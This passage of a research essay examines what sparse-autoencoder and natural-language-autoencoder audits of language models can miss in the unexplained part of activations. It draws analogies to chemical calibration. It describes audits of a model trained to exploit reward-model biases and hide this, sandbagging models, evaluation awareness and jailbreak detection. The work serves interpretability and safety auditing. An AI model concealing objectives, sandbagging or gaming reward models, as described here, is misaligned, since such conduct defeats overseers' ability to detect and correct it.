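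The new SAEs also preserved the model's predictions better when each SAE received unmodified activations. Replacing four layers in sequence allowed errors to build up, and in this test the new SAEs did better only with 160 or more active directions. With 40, they did worse but identified known concepts more accurately (87.9% compared with 84.9%).

Subtracting a prediction differs from subtracting a known component because it can change a feature's coefficient. Suppose a later layer writes a new feature with coefficient f along direction v, and f̂ is the part predicted from the earlier activation. The SAE then receives (f − f̂)v, which has the correct direction but the wrong coefficient. On tokens where the feature is absent, f is zero but f̂ usually isn't, so a coefficient that was sparse and non-negative may become neither. Sparsity and non-negativity are two of the properties that uniqueness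 results for SAEs often rely on.

Poduval and colleagues list evaluations of reconstruction, overlap between directions, and the usefulness of the features. None compares the directions learned in separate runs. Less overlap makes the coefficients easier to determine for a given dictionary, but two runs could still learn different dictionaries, each with little overlap between its directions.

### Learning the rest alongside known directions

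A semi-supervised SAE would keep the trusted directions S₁ fixed and learn S₂ at the same time, by minimising the average of

‖h − S₁c₁ − S₂c₂‖² + λ₁‖c₁‖₁ + λ₂‖c₂‖₁

A two-dimensional example shows how much the decomposition depends on the penalties. Let the known direction be a = (1, 0) and the unknown one b = (0.6, 0.8). Coefficients can't be negative, and the penalties are small enough for reconstruction to be almost exact. The second coordinate of each activation is 0.8 times the amount of b, so the analyst knows how b varies before learning its direction.

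Training finds the wrong direction for the unknown feature if the analyst leaves the known directions unpenalised (λ₁ = 0) because they are already trusted. If the SAE uses b itself, the penalty for one unit of b is λ₂. If the SAE learns (0, 1) instead, it can rebuild the same activation from 0.8 units of that direction and 0.6 unpenalised units of a, for a penalty of only 0.8λ₂. The known feature then appears to be active whenever the unknown one is.

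If both penalties equal λ, the total penalty is 1.4λ for the false solution and λ for the true one, so training favours b. The learned direction also can't be closer to a than b is, because tokens with b but without a would then need a negative amount of a. The learned direction is therefore correct as long as some tokens contain b without a. Manne's theorems for chromatography similarly depend on components being absent. If a accompanies b on every token, the learned direction can drift towards a and merge the two.

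This calculation leaves out noise, superposition and any second unknown feature. It suggests that known directions can help identify unknown ones in an SAE, but it is not evidence that they do so in a language model.

### Paired inputs and feedback

Pairs of texts that differ in only a few concepts give another kind of partial knowledge. If activations are sums of concept directions, subtracting one text's activation from the other's cancels everything the two texts share. If only one concept changed, the difference has that concept's direction. If some pairs differ only in concepts A and B, and others only in A and C, their differences lie in two planes, and by Manne's argument A's direction is the line the planes share.

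The analyst doesn't need to know how much each concept changed, but must know that nothing else changed, which is hard to guarantee for edited texts. Differences can also be negative, so methods that rely on non-negative coefficients no longer apply.

People can give feedback after the decomposition. Bender and colleagues used a public SAE with 6,144 directions to examine a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. Their method ranks directions by how often an edit along them changes the classifier's decision, then shows a person the images before and after the edit. One direction represented a view down a receding railway track, a shortcut that has nothing to do with the type of car. Training the classifier not to rely on it raised average accuracy across groups from 96.4% to 97.2%.

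A person makes one decision for each direction, which is much less work than labelling every image. But because the person only selects from an existing dictionary, this feedback can identify a harmful shortcut without making the dictionary any more unique. To do that, the feedback would have to affect how the directions are learned, for instance by fixing the approved ones and retraining the others.

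### The missing test of stability

These studies show that known directions can make activations easier to read and edit, but not that fixing some directions makes the learned ones more nearly unique. The Jacobian lens learns no further directions, Bender and colleagues leave the remaining directions arbitrary, and Poduval and colleagues subtract a prediction instead of named components.

To test this directly, researchers would train SAEs on the same activations with, say, 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 fixed directions, using several random seeds for each. They would then compare only the learned directions and their coefficients across seeds, because the fixed directions are the same for every seed. Nelson and colleagues' results for Pythia-160M are a starting point for the case with no fixed directions.

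A few known directions may not help much. If the formula for spectra applied to a dictionary of 4,096 directions, fixing 100 of them would remove only 2.4% of the free numbers. The formula doesn't strictly apply, because the dictionary is overcomplete and sparsity already rules out many alternatives, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

The choice of directions probably matters as much as their number. Fixing the directions of common features might add little, because SAEs tend to find those features in every run anyway. Directions for rarer features would be more useful, just as a chemist gains most from measuring a substance whose spectrum is hard to infer from the mixtures.

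The experiment would also need a control with the same number of random fixed directions, and the learned directions would have to start from different values in each run. *Ablating Archetypes* found that a shared starting dictionary alone can make SAEs agree, and that agreement would be easy to mistake for a benefit of the references.

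## What does the unexplained part of an activation contain?

When a component is missing from the dictionary, some of its signal ends up in the coefficients of the known directions, as with the two dyes, and only the rest reaches the residual.

### Where the signal of a missing component goes

Let the columns of R be the reference directions and c their true amounts. Suppose an activation also contains d units of an unmodelled component u:

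h = Rc + du

Least squares estimates the amounts by multiplying h by the pseudoinverse R⁺. If the references are linearly independent, R⁺R is the identity matrix, so the estimate is

R⁺h = c + dR⁺u

and the residual is

h − RR⁺h = d(u − RR⁺u)

The vector RR⁺u is the part of u that a weighted sum of the references can reproduce. All of it appears in the fit as extra amounts of the references.

If the references are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the missing component u is (1, 1, 0.1), a sample with one unit of the first reference, none of the second and one unit of u is (2, 1, 0.1). Fitting the two references to this sample gives coefficients of 2 and 1, although the true values are 1 and 0. The residual is (0, 0, 0.1), which accounts for 0.2% of the sample's squared length. An analyst who looked only at that percentage would conclude that almost nothing was missing, even though u is the largest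 component in the sample.

Requiring non-negative coefficients would not help here, because both fitted coefficients are already positive. (A contaminated reference causes a different error, which falls on the coefficients of the other components.)

How much u affects the coefficients depends on the references. On average, m references in p dimensions capture m/p of a random direction's squared length. For 100 references and 4,096 coordinates, that is 2.4%, so nearly all of a random missing component would stay in the residual. But related concepts can overlap much more than random directions do. If u has a cosine of 0.3 with a single reference of the same length, 91% of its squared length stays in the residual, but each unit of u still adds 0.3 units to the reference's coefficient. If the references span the whole space, as the Jacobian lens vectors do in some layers, an unrestricted fit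 leaves no residual.

### How chemists watch for unknown substances

Chemists often calibrate an instrument on mixtures of known substances and then measure new samples. A new sample may contain an interferent, a substance that affects the reading but was missing from the calibration. Two routine statistics can indicate that an interferent may be present.

The residual statistic, usually written Q, is the sum of the squared residuals for one sample. An unusually large value suggests that the sample contains something new. In the example, Q is 0.01. If the instrument's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 at each wavelength, the third reading is ten standard deviations from zero, and the chemist will notice. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the reading looks like noise. The error in each coefficient is 1 in both cases.

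Leverage measures how far a sample's fitted amounts ĉ lie from those in the calibration samples:

ĉᵀ(CᵀC)⁻¹ĉ

Here the rows of C are the amounts in the calibration samples. Suppose there are three samples, with amounts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each has a leverage of 2/3. The new sample has fitted amounts of (2, 1) and a leverage of 2, which would make a chemist suspect an interferent. But a genuine mixture of two units of the first substance and one of the second has the same leverage, so a high value doesn't prove that an interferent is present.

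A low value doesn't rule one out either. One unit of u alone gives fitted amounts of (1, 1), the same as the third calibration sample, so its leverage is an unremarkable 2/3, and its Q is still only 0.01. With noisy readings, this sample, which contains neither known substance, would pass both checks as an ordinary mixture of the two.

The net analyte signal helps to predict how much damage an interferent would do. It is the part of a substance's spectrum that is perpendicular to the spectra of all the other modelled components. If n is this vector for the first substance, the fitted amount is

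ĉ₁ = nᵀh / nᵀn

so each unit of an interferent u adds nᵀu / nᵀn to the result. In the example, n is (1, 0, 0) and the addition is 1. An interferent with the spectrum (0, 1, 0.1) would add nothing to the first substance's amount, though it would inflate the second's.

Even if the chemist identifies u and includes it in the model, the first substance remains hard to measure. Because u overlaps with it so strongly, the length of its net analyte signal shrinks from 1 to about 0.1, and noise in the readings causes about ten times as much error in the fitted amount.

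As in Manne's first theorem, samples that lack the substance can be enough to compute n, but they do not reveal an interferent that occurs only alongside the substance. No statistic based on the residual can detect a component that lies within the span of the references.

An auditor could calculate Q for each token in the same way, but choosing a threshold would be difficult. For a well-calibrated instrument, the residual on ordinary samples is mostly noise and can be very small. But if an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained on ordinary text, a residual of 0.2% is a hundredth of the usual size and would not be flagged.

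### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers call the residual of an SAE its dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of it they could predict from the activation. They ran public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 texts, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This gave about 247,000 activations.

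A linear regression predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the residual's squared length. Depending on the SAE, a second regression predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the residual vector itself, averaged across its coordinates. The vector was less predictable for SAEs with more directions or more active directions per token.

This result would be trivial for a fixed set of references, because the residual would be (I − RR⁺)h, a linear function of the activation. A linear regression would predict it perfectly, whatever the residual contained. An SAE uses different directions for different tokens, so its residual is not necessarily a linear function of the activation. Engels and colleagues take the predictability to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. Shi and colleagues point out that this does not show whether those subspaces contain interpretable features.

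Larger SAEs leave less unexplained, but the improvement slows. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of directions. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 directions and 22% for about a million. However large the SAE, it never falls below 18.6%, although this floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested. Larger SAEs also had most trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones.

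Engels and colleagues suggest that the residual has three sources:

- features that the SAE has not learned
- a dense part of the activation that no sparse sum can describe
- errors that the SAE introduces when it estimates the features it has learned

In the middle layers, the linearly predictable part of the residual shrank as SAEs grew, while the rest stayed roughly constant. That would make sense if the unlearned features were mainly in the predictable part and the SAE's own errors were mainly in the rest. To check this, the researchers treated SAE reconstructions as activations and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense part and the introduced errors correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method did not work on sums of random vectors, though, so it may depend on how SAE directions are arranged.

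The two parts differed less when new SAEs were trained on them. Neither part decomposed well into sparse features, since the new SAEs left 54% of the predictable part and 59% of the other part unexplained. Descriptions of features from the predictable part were about five percentage points more accurate than those from the other part.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites more direct evidence that SAEs miss features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE of its activations with 34 million directions had features for only about 60% of them. In another study, SAEs trained on chats had features for refusal, but SAEs trained on general text did not.

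O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. Their SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than public SAEs trained on general text, and left residuals that were smaller and less linearly predictable. This supports the idea that a general SAE lacks room for many specialised features. The result doesn't show that a medical SAE finds everything relevant to medicine, because a residual remained and a missing feature can also affect the coefficients.

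Supervised decompositions also leave useful information in the remainder. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) extracts one subspace for each of two tasks and keeps the remainder only to rebuild the activations. In one experiment, the two subspaces represented content and category, and the remainder was better than either subspace for retrieving items of the same style.

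### When one direction dominates the variance

The share of variance explained can also be high just because one direction is easy to reconstruct. Language models often produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put 70% to 99.9% of the middle layers' variance in a single direction, the first principal component.

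If w is that direction's share of the variance, the total unexplained share is

w × (unexplained share along the direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. When w is near 1, the second term is also tiny, even if the SAE reconstructs the other directions poorly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

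Leaving out the first token solves the problem in some models. It reduces the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share is still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

The dominant direction also makes SAEs less stable. An SAE can represent it with one feature, or with several features that each point partly along it and cancel one another in other directions. Both options reconstruct it equally well, so different runs learn different sets of features. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run.

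Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in other runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. This is a limited version of the missing test of partial supervision, because it fixes only one direction and that direction does not represent a named concept. It stabilised the most important features, but still only 44–68% of features across the whole dictionary recurred.

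### Three meanings of "unexplained"

So far, "unexplained" has referred to variance in the activations, but researchers who trace computations through a network also use the word for other quantities.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a sparse dictionary whose features each read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the tokens and active features influence other features and the output. They added error nodes to supply the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Error nodes influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what produced them.

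Two scores measure how much influence comes from error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight given to nodes that matter more for the output. It was 0.80, so the other 20% came from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output along paths that avoid error nodes entirely. It was 0.61, so the other 39% passed through error nodes.

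The two scores are consistent, because errors accumulate over longer paths. The average path had 2.3 steps. If 80% of the input at each step is free of errors, about 0.8^2.3, or 60%, of the influence should be free of them too. Transcoders trained separately for each layer had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but their paths averaged 3.7 steps and their replacement score was only 0.37.

A third quantity is the share of prompts that researchers cannot explain to their own satisfaction. Shi and colleagues cite a case study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, in which attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The case-study researchers call this their own judgement and say it is hard to quantify.

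| What remains unexplained | Model | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of activations | Claude 3 Sonnet | At most 35% |
| MLP outputs (normalised error) | 18-layer model | About 11.5% |
| Weighted inputs to graph nodes | 18-layer model | 20% |
| Influence along paths from prompt to output | 18-layer model | 39% |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 75% |

The three figures for the 18-layer model all describe the same transcoder, so a transcoder can have a low reconstruction error and still leave much of the output unexplained.

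Averages also hide large differences between prompts. In one example, a user used scrambled spelling and capital letters to disguise a request for a program that searches for passwords. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

A graph can also be unsatisfying for reasons unrelated to error nodes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed how the model produced the letter B but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. That step depended on attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, which the method takes as given.

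### Variance and behaviour

The variance a direction explains can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's behaviour. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) studied the highest-variance direction (the first principal component) of the activations before layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. At every token except the first, they replaced the activation's value along this direction with one from another text. This barely changed the model's output probabilities. The KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, was 0.01. Doing the same to any of the next 29 principal components had a larger effect.

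An SAE trained to reconstruct activations can still use many features for such a direction. Braun and colleagues found a cluster of related features, with 593 from a standard SAE and only 2 from an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and its later activations. At layer 6, an SAE of the second kind needed about 37 active features per token, compared with 69 for a standard SAE, and increased the model's prediction loss slightly less, but it reconstructed the layer 6 activations less accurately.

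The opposite also happens. Swapping the small J-space part of a concept vector changed answers more often than swapping the much larger remainder. Residuals can also contain both. *ScopeSAE* (2026) splits the residual into a part aligned with the model's predictions and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the aligned part back to the reconstruction reduced the prediction loss by 0.111, while leaving out the perpendicular part made some reconstructions predict better than the original activations. Such a reconstruction is useful for finding what matters to prediction, but it no longer behaves exactly like the activation it replaces.

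The size of the residual can still indicate, on average, how much it affects the model's loss. When Engels and colleagues added either the linearly predictable part of the residual or the rest back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part they added. This pattern can hold on average over many directions even if it doesn't hold for individual ones.

The pattern also seems not to hold for individual prompts. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at the same point in Gemma-3 1B on three tasks. It measures how often the features' effects wrongly predict whether changing several features together will strengthen or weaken a behaviour. These errors correlated only weakly with the unexplained variance (−0.11 to −0.01). They correlated more strongly with a measure of how poorly the features' effects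 combine to explain behaviour (0.27 to 0.43).

Behavioural tests can also mislead. Removing a feature can damage the model's predictions because of how the SAE divided the activation, even if the network doesn't use that feature as a unit. Delisle and Tan found this in four models with a dominant direction. For each of the 50 most damaging features, they removed only the part outside the dominant direction, which left the SAE's reconstruction of that direction intact. This caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature, probably because the other features no longer cancelled out.

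The scale of a behavioural score also affects how good a reconstruction looks. Researchers often report the share of the loss that an SAE recovers, compared with setting the whole activation to zero. Suppose a model's loss is 2 normally, 12 with the activation set to zero and 3 with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE has recovered 90% of the loss, but a language model is much worse with a loss of 3 than with a loss of 2. O'Neill and colleagues cite a more informative comparison for GPT-4. When reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features replaced its activations, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

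## What can a safety audit miss when part of the activation is unexplained?

If an auditor finds a large coefficient for "deception", they can check it by reading the transcript or editing the activation. A coefficient near zero is harder to check. The auditor usually wants to conclude that the model isn't deceiving anyone, and that conclusion rests on four premises:

1. If the model were deceiving the user, deception would appear as a component of the activations, at the layer and tokens that the auditor examines.
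2. The dictionary contains that component.
3. The fit gives the component its correct coefficient.
4. The coefficient is low.

The auditor observes only the fourth. The others can fail in several ways.

| What goes wrong | Failed premise | What the auditor sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model represents deception at another layer, or not as a direction | 1 | No sign of deception |
| The dictionary has no direction for deception | 2 | Slightly raised coefficients for other features, and a residual |
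| A narrower feature, such as "falsified test results", absorbs it | 3 | A low coefficient for deception and a high one for the narrower feature |
| Several decompositions fit equally well | 3 | A low coefficient in one run and a high one in another |
| The encoder discards a weak coefficient | 3 | A coefficient of zero, with the signal in the residual |

The case in the fourth row can occur even when the auditor knows every direction. The earlier example used the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the third represents deception, the auditor can fit the activation (1, 1) exactly with either no deception or 1.25 units of it.

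### A model with a hidden objective

To measure how often audits miss something, researchers need a model with a known problem. Anthropic trained one in 2025 for a blind auditing game. The model was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. It was then taught to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the study said reward models score such recipes higher.

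Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The game therefore doesn't show how much SAEs, one of the teams' tools, contributed. In replies to a study of SAEs, Sam Marks, one of the game's designers, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning had proved a good baseline.

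In later experiments, AI agents attempted the task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Bricken and colleagues in which the second premise fails. Agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about the invented study.

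### Reading activations as text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the list of coefficients with a written description. Their natural-language autoencoder (NLA) has two networks that start as copies of the model being studied. One turns an activation h into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training favours texts that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. An auditor can read the text directly and isn't limited to a fixed dictionary.

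The NLAs in the paper explain 60% to 80% of the variance, which leaves 20% to 40% unexplained. An NLA's description can also include things that aren't in the text. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Deleting true statements from the descriptions damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used to verify individual statements. The researchers therefore trust general themes that recur at several tokens more than specific details.

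One test compared an NLA and an SAE on the model with the hidden objective, after training both on generic data that did not include the invented study. Agents with the NLA could identify the cause of the model's behaviour even without access to its training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any setting. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but the agents' reports cited no feature for the general idea of exploiting reward models.

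This NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights instead of the activation. This doesn't matter to an auditor who wants a lead, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence about what the activation contained.

The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs at a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who examined only the later layer could have wrongly concluded that the model had no concept of reward models.

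### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker long before the reply began. This led the auditors to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The training data confirmed the finding, so it didn't matter that the NLA left part of each activation unexplained.

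In a second case, the auditors rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Partly because the earlier descriptions didn't mention deception, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

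They supported this with an attribution graph, which showed that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and relied more on that answer than on the tool's. The graph doesn't show whether the model had planned to hide the discrepancy. The main evidence that it hadn't is that earlier descriptions didn't mention deception.

The researchers also looked for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model treats a conversation as a test. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if the description of any token referred to a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts met this criterion, both conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its output.

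In a scenario that tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected any awareness of one. The 50 tokens usually didn't include the short passage where the model said so, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention a test.

Sampling alone limits what such an audit can find. Even if the NLA detected every concept at the tokens it examined, a sample of 50 tokens would have a 95% chance of including a concept only if that concept were present at about 5.8% of tokens. Examining every token takes a lot of compute because the NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

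### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes how the company tested the model, has a section on the model's internals. It covers features for "transgressive action" and the monitoring of activations during training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, the SAE read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In the other model, the same depth was too late for the NLAs to reveal the hidden objective, so reading one layer may not be enough.

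Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places this kind of analysis under "Reliability of this alignment assessment". Behavioural tests supply most of the evidence, so the analysis has a more modest role than certifying that a model has no harmful goals.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports a score for each transcript. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools examines the transcript, and a judge scores each internal state from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the state is "absent from the readouts", and a score of 6 or higher means the readouts connect it to something the model did. For evaluation awareness, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

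The wording "absent from the readouts" is accurate, but the scale has no separate score for a state that the tools cannot read. The percentages count transcripts and don't indicate how much of the activations the tools explain. The 43% is evidence that awareness is common, but it doesn't show that the model was unaware in the other transcripts. Scores from 2 to 5 include cases where awareness was present but had no visible connection to the model's choices.

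cheema's main criticism is that the card says little about how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. A better decomposition would not answer that on its own. Researchers would also have to change the amount of awareness and see what the model does.

### Harmful intent outside the dictionary

The clearest measurement of the safety-relevant information an SAE loses comes from Google DeepMind. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the 4,046 training prompts used jailbreaks, wording meant to get past a model's safeguards. The 3,850 test prompts came from other sources, with jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen.

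Each classifier's score was its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A linear probe on the full activations scored above 0.999 on the new prompts. Classifiers based on a single SAE feature did much worse. Classifiers with about 20 features fit the training data but still did worse than the linear probe on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

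Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, using all the features at once. On familiar kinds of prompt, these probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations. On the new prompts, they scored 0.048 lower with the public SAE and 0.039 lower with the one given further training. At the 0.048 loss, the probe ranks about one pair in twenty wrongly, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for the original activations. The reconstructions kept enough information to recognise familiar attacks, but lost some of what helped the probe recognise new ones.

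Marks objected that classifiers using only a few features don't test whether an SAE is complete. Even a perfect SAE might not help, because "harmful intent" as labeled may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. The DeepMind side replied that auditors care about harmful intent, and that a large gap counts against SAEs whether the concept is unnatural or the SAE is poor.

Marks's objection is convincing for the classifiers with few features, but it doesn't explain why probes perform worse on the SAE's reconstructions. A perfect SAE would reproduce the activations exactly, so a probe would perform equally well on the reconstructions and the original activations. The 0.048 loss in performance must come from what the SAE left out or distorted.

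A simple calculation would locate the missing signal more precisely. If w is the linear probe trained on the original activations, its score for an activation splits exactly into two parts:

w·h = w·ĥ + w·e

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and e is the residual. If w·e alone separated harmful from harmless prompts, the residual would contain a usable warning. Smith and colleagues trained a new probe on the reconstructions, but this cannot show directly whether w·e separates the prompts, because the new probe may use a different direction from w.

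*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) reports a result similar to DeepMind's. It compared SAE-based classifiers with simpler methods on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for SAEs, even with scarce or noisy data.

### What an incomplete audit is still worth

The J-space swaps and the high-variance directions with almost no effect on output suggest that the unexplained part might matter little. A smaller unexplained share also doesn't guarantee a better audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied NLAs for three Claude models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 explained the least variance but scored best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions revealed known information. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

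These findings are reassuring about the average residual, but an auditor worries about a particular component that may be rare. The DeepMind experiment shows that a residual can matter for the kind of concept an audit looks for.

A stronger defence is that auditors can use SAEs to look for problems without claiming to find them all. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that most negative results come from tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance and then detects or steers it. SAEs have the advantage when the task is to find concepts that nobody has named.

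In the DeepMind study, for example, Smith and colleagues noticed while preparing their data that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data, which also made the linear probe more likely to learn something general. Simpler methods might have found the same flaw, though, as they did in the work of Kantamneni and colleagues.

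SAEs can help auditors find concepts they didn't know to look for, but only if the SAE's features cover them. In the hidden-objective audit, the agents didn't know the general concept, and it was apparently missing from the SAE trained on generic data. An unsuccessful search therefore doesn't show that there is nothing to find.

Marks distinguishes approximate interpretability from "enumerative safety", the hope of listing everything a model represents and checking that nothing on the list is dangerous. Only enumerative safety needs a complete and accurate decomposition. Marks thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague version should already be useful. The faulty translations found in the Opus 4.6 audit support this view.

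A clean audit result is more reassuring when the audit has higher recall, meaning that it finds a larger share of real problems. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit raises a false alarm for 4% of models without one. With a recall of 95%, a clean result lowers the probability to 0.6%. With a recall of 50%, it lowers the probability only to 5.5%. If the audit cannot detect the objective, it flags 4% of models whether or not they have one, and the probability stays at 10%.

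Developers can also combine an audit with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models is very unlikely. Its four supporting arguments draw on the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and an analysis of how the company trained the models. Such a case can hold even if the assessment relies on an imperfect decomposition, as long as the other three arguments don't rely on the same readings. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

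### Planting something to find

Chemists test a method by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and checking how much the method recovers. Auditors can similarly plant a known problem in a model and check whether an audit finds it, as in the hidden-objective game. The game tests the whole audit, from collecting evidence to interpreting it, but one trained model gives only one example of a problem, and auditors need many to estimate recall. If an audit found the planted problem in all of 30 independent trials, its recall would probably be at least 90%.

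For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers used public SAEs to examine a model they already knew had been trained to underperform on tests. A feature described as "the assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active on tests than in ordinary chat. The researchers were divided on whether this would have helped auditors who didn't know what to look for. Auditors could detect a feature with such an innocuous description without recognising it as a warning, so recall should cover both detection and recognition.

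It takes less work to add a direction to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a vector for being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector increased the test awareness described in the NLA's output, and subtracting the vector reduced it. They changed the activations while the model was writing, so the responses may have changed too, and some of the difference in the NLA's output may have come from the new text. Adding the vector to activations from a fixed text would avoid this problem.

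What the test measures depends on which direction the auditor plants. If the auditor fits independent reference directions by least squares and adds 0.5 units of one of them to an activation, that direction's coefficient will always rise by exactly 0.5, so the test cannot fail. An SAE can miss the added direction because its encoder discards weak coefficients. To learn what happens to concepts missing from the dictionary, the auditor should remove a known direction from the dictionary before adding it to the activation, then check whether the other coefficients or the residual reveal it.

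### Editing only the residual

To test whether the residual affects behaviour, an auditor can combine the reconstruction from one text with the residual from another. Let A be a text in which the model answers honestly and B a similar text in which it deceives. The auditor replaces the activation for A with

ĥ_A + e_B

and lets the model continue. If it now deceives more often, the residual contains something that promotes deception. Residuals from other honest texts should serve as a control, because any unfamiliar combination may disturb the model.

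The auditor must also run the SAE again on the edited activation. The encoder reads the whole activation, so editing the residual can change the coefficients, and the edit's effect may then come through the dictionary components. Researchers have already run a version of this test on language models in the J-space experiments. Swapping the remainder lost most of its effect once they held the J-space coefficients fixed. An audit could use the same design with a harmful behaviour as the outcome.

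### Repeating the audit across the feasible set

SAEs trained with different random seeds learn partly different features, so an auditor can repeat the audit with several SAEs to see whether the conclusion changes. Comparing their features, as researchers have done, is not enough, because two SAEs may divide deception into different features and still flag the same transcripts.

With a fixed dictionary, the auditor can calculate the smallest and largest coefficients for deception among all decompositions that fit the activation well enough. If the dictionary is overcomplete, so many decompositions fit that this range will often be too wide to be useful unless the auditor also limits the total of the coefficients.

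Suppose the coefficients in the earlier example with the activation (1, 1) must be non-negative. If their total can be at most 2, the deception coefficient can be anywhere from 0 to 1.25. If the total can be at most 1.5, the deception coefficient must be 1.25. The verdict therefore depends on the limit the auditor chose, which is a reason to report results for several limits. If the deception coefficient stays low under all of these limits, the third premise is much safer, though the dictionary may still lack the right direction.

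NLAs allow a simpler version because they can describe the same activation differently each time. Rewording these descriptions or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained, so ambiguity in wording is harmless. It would be concerning if the descriptions differed on whether the model is deceiving someone.

### Reporting a detection limit

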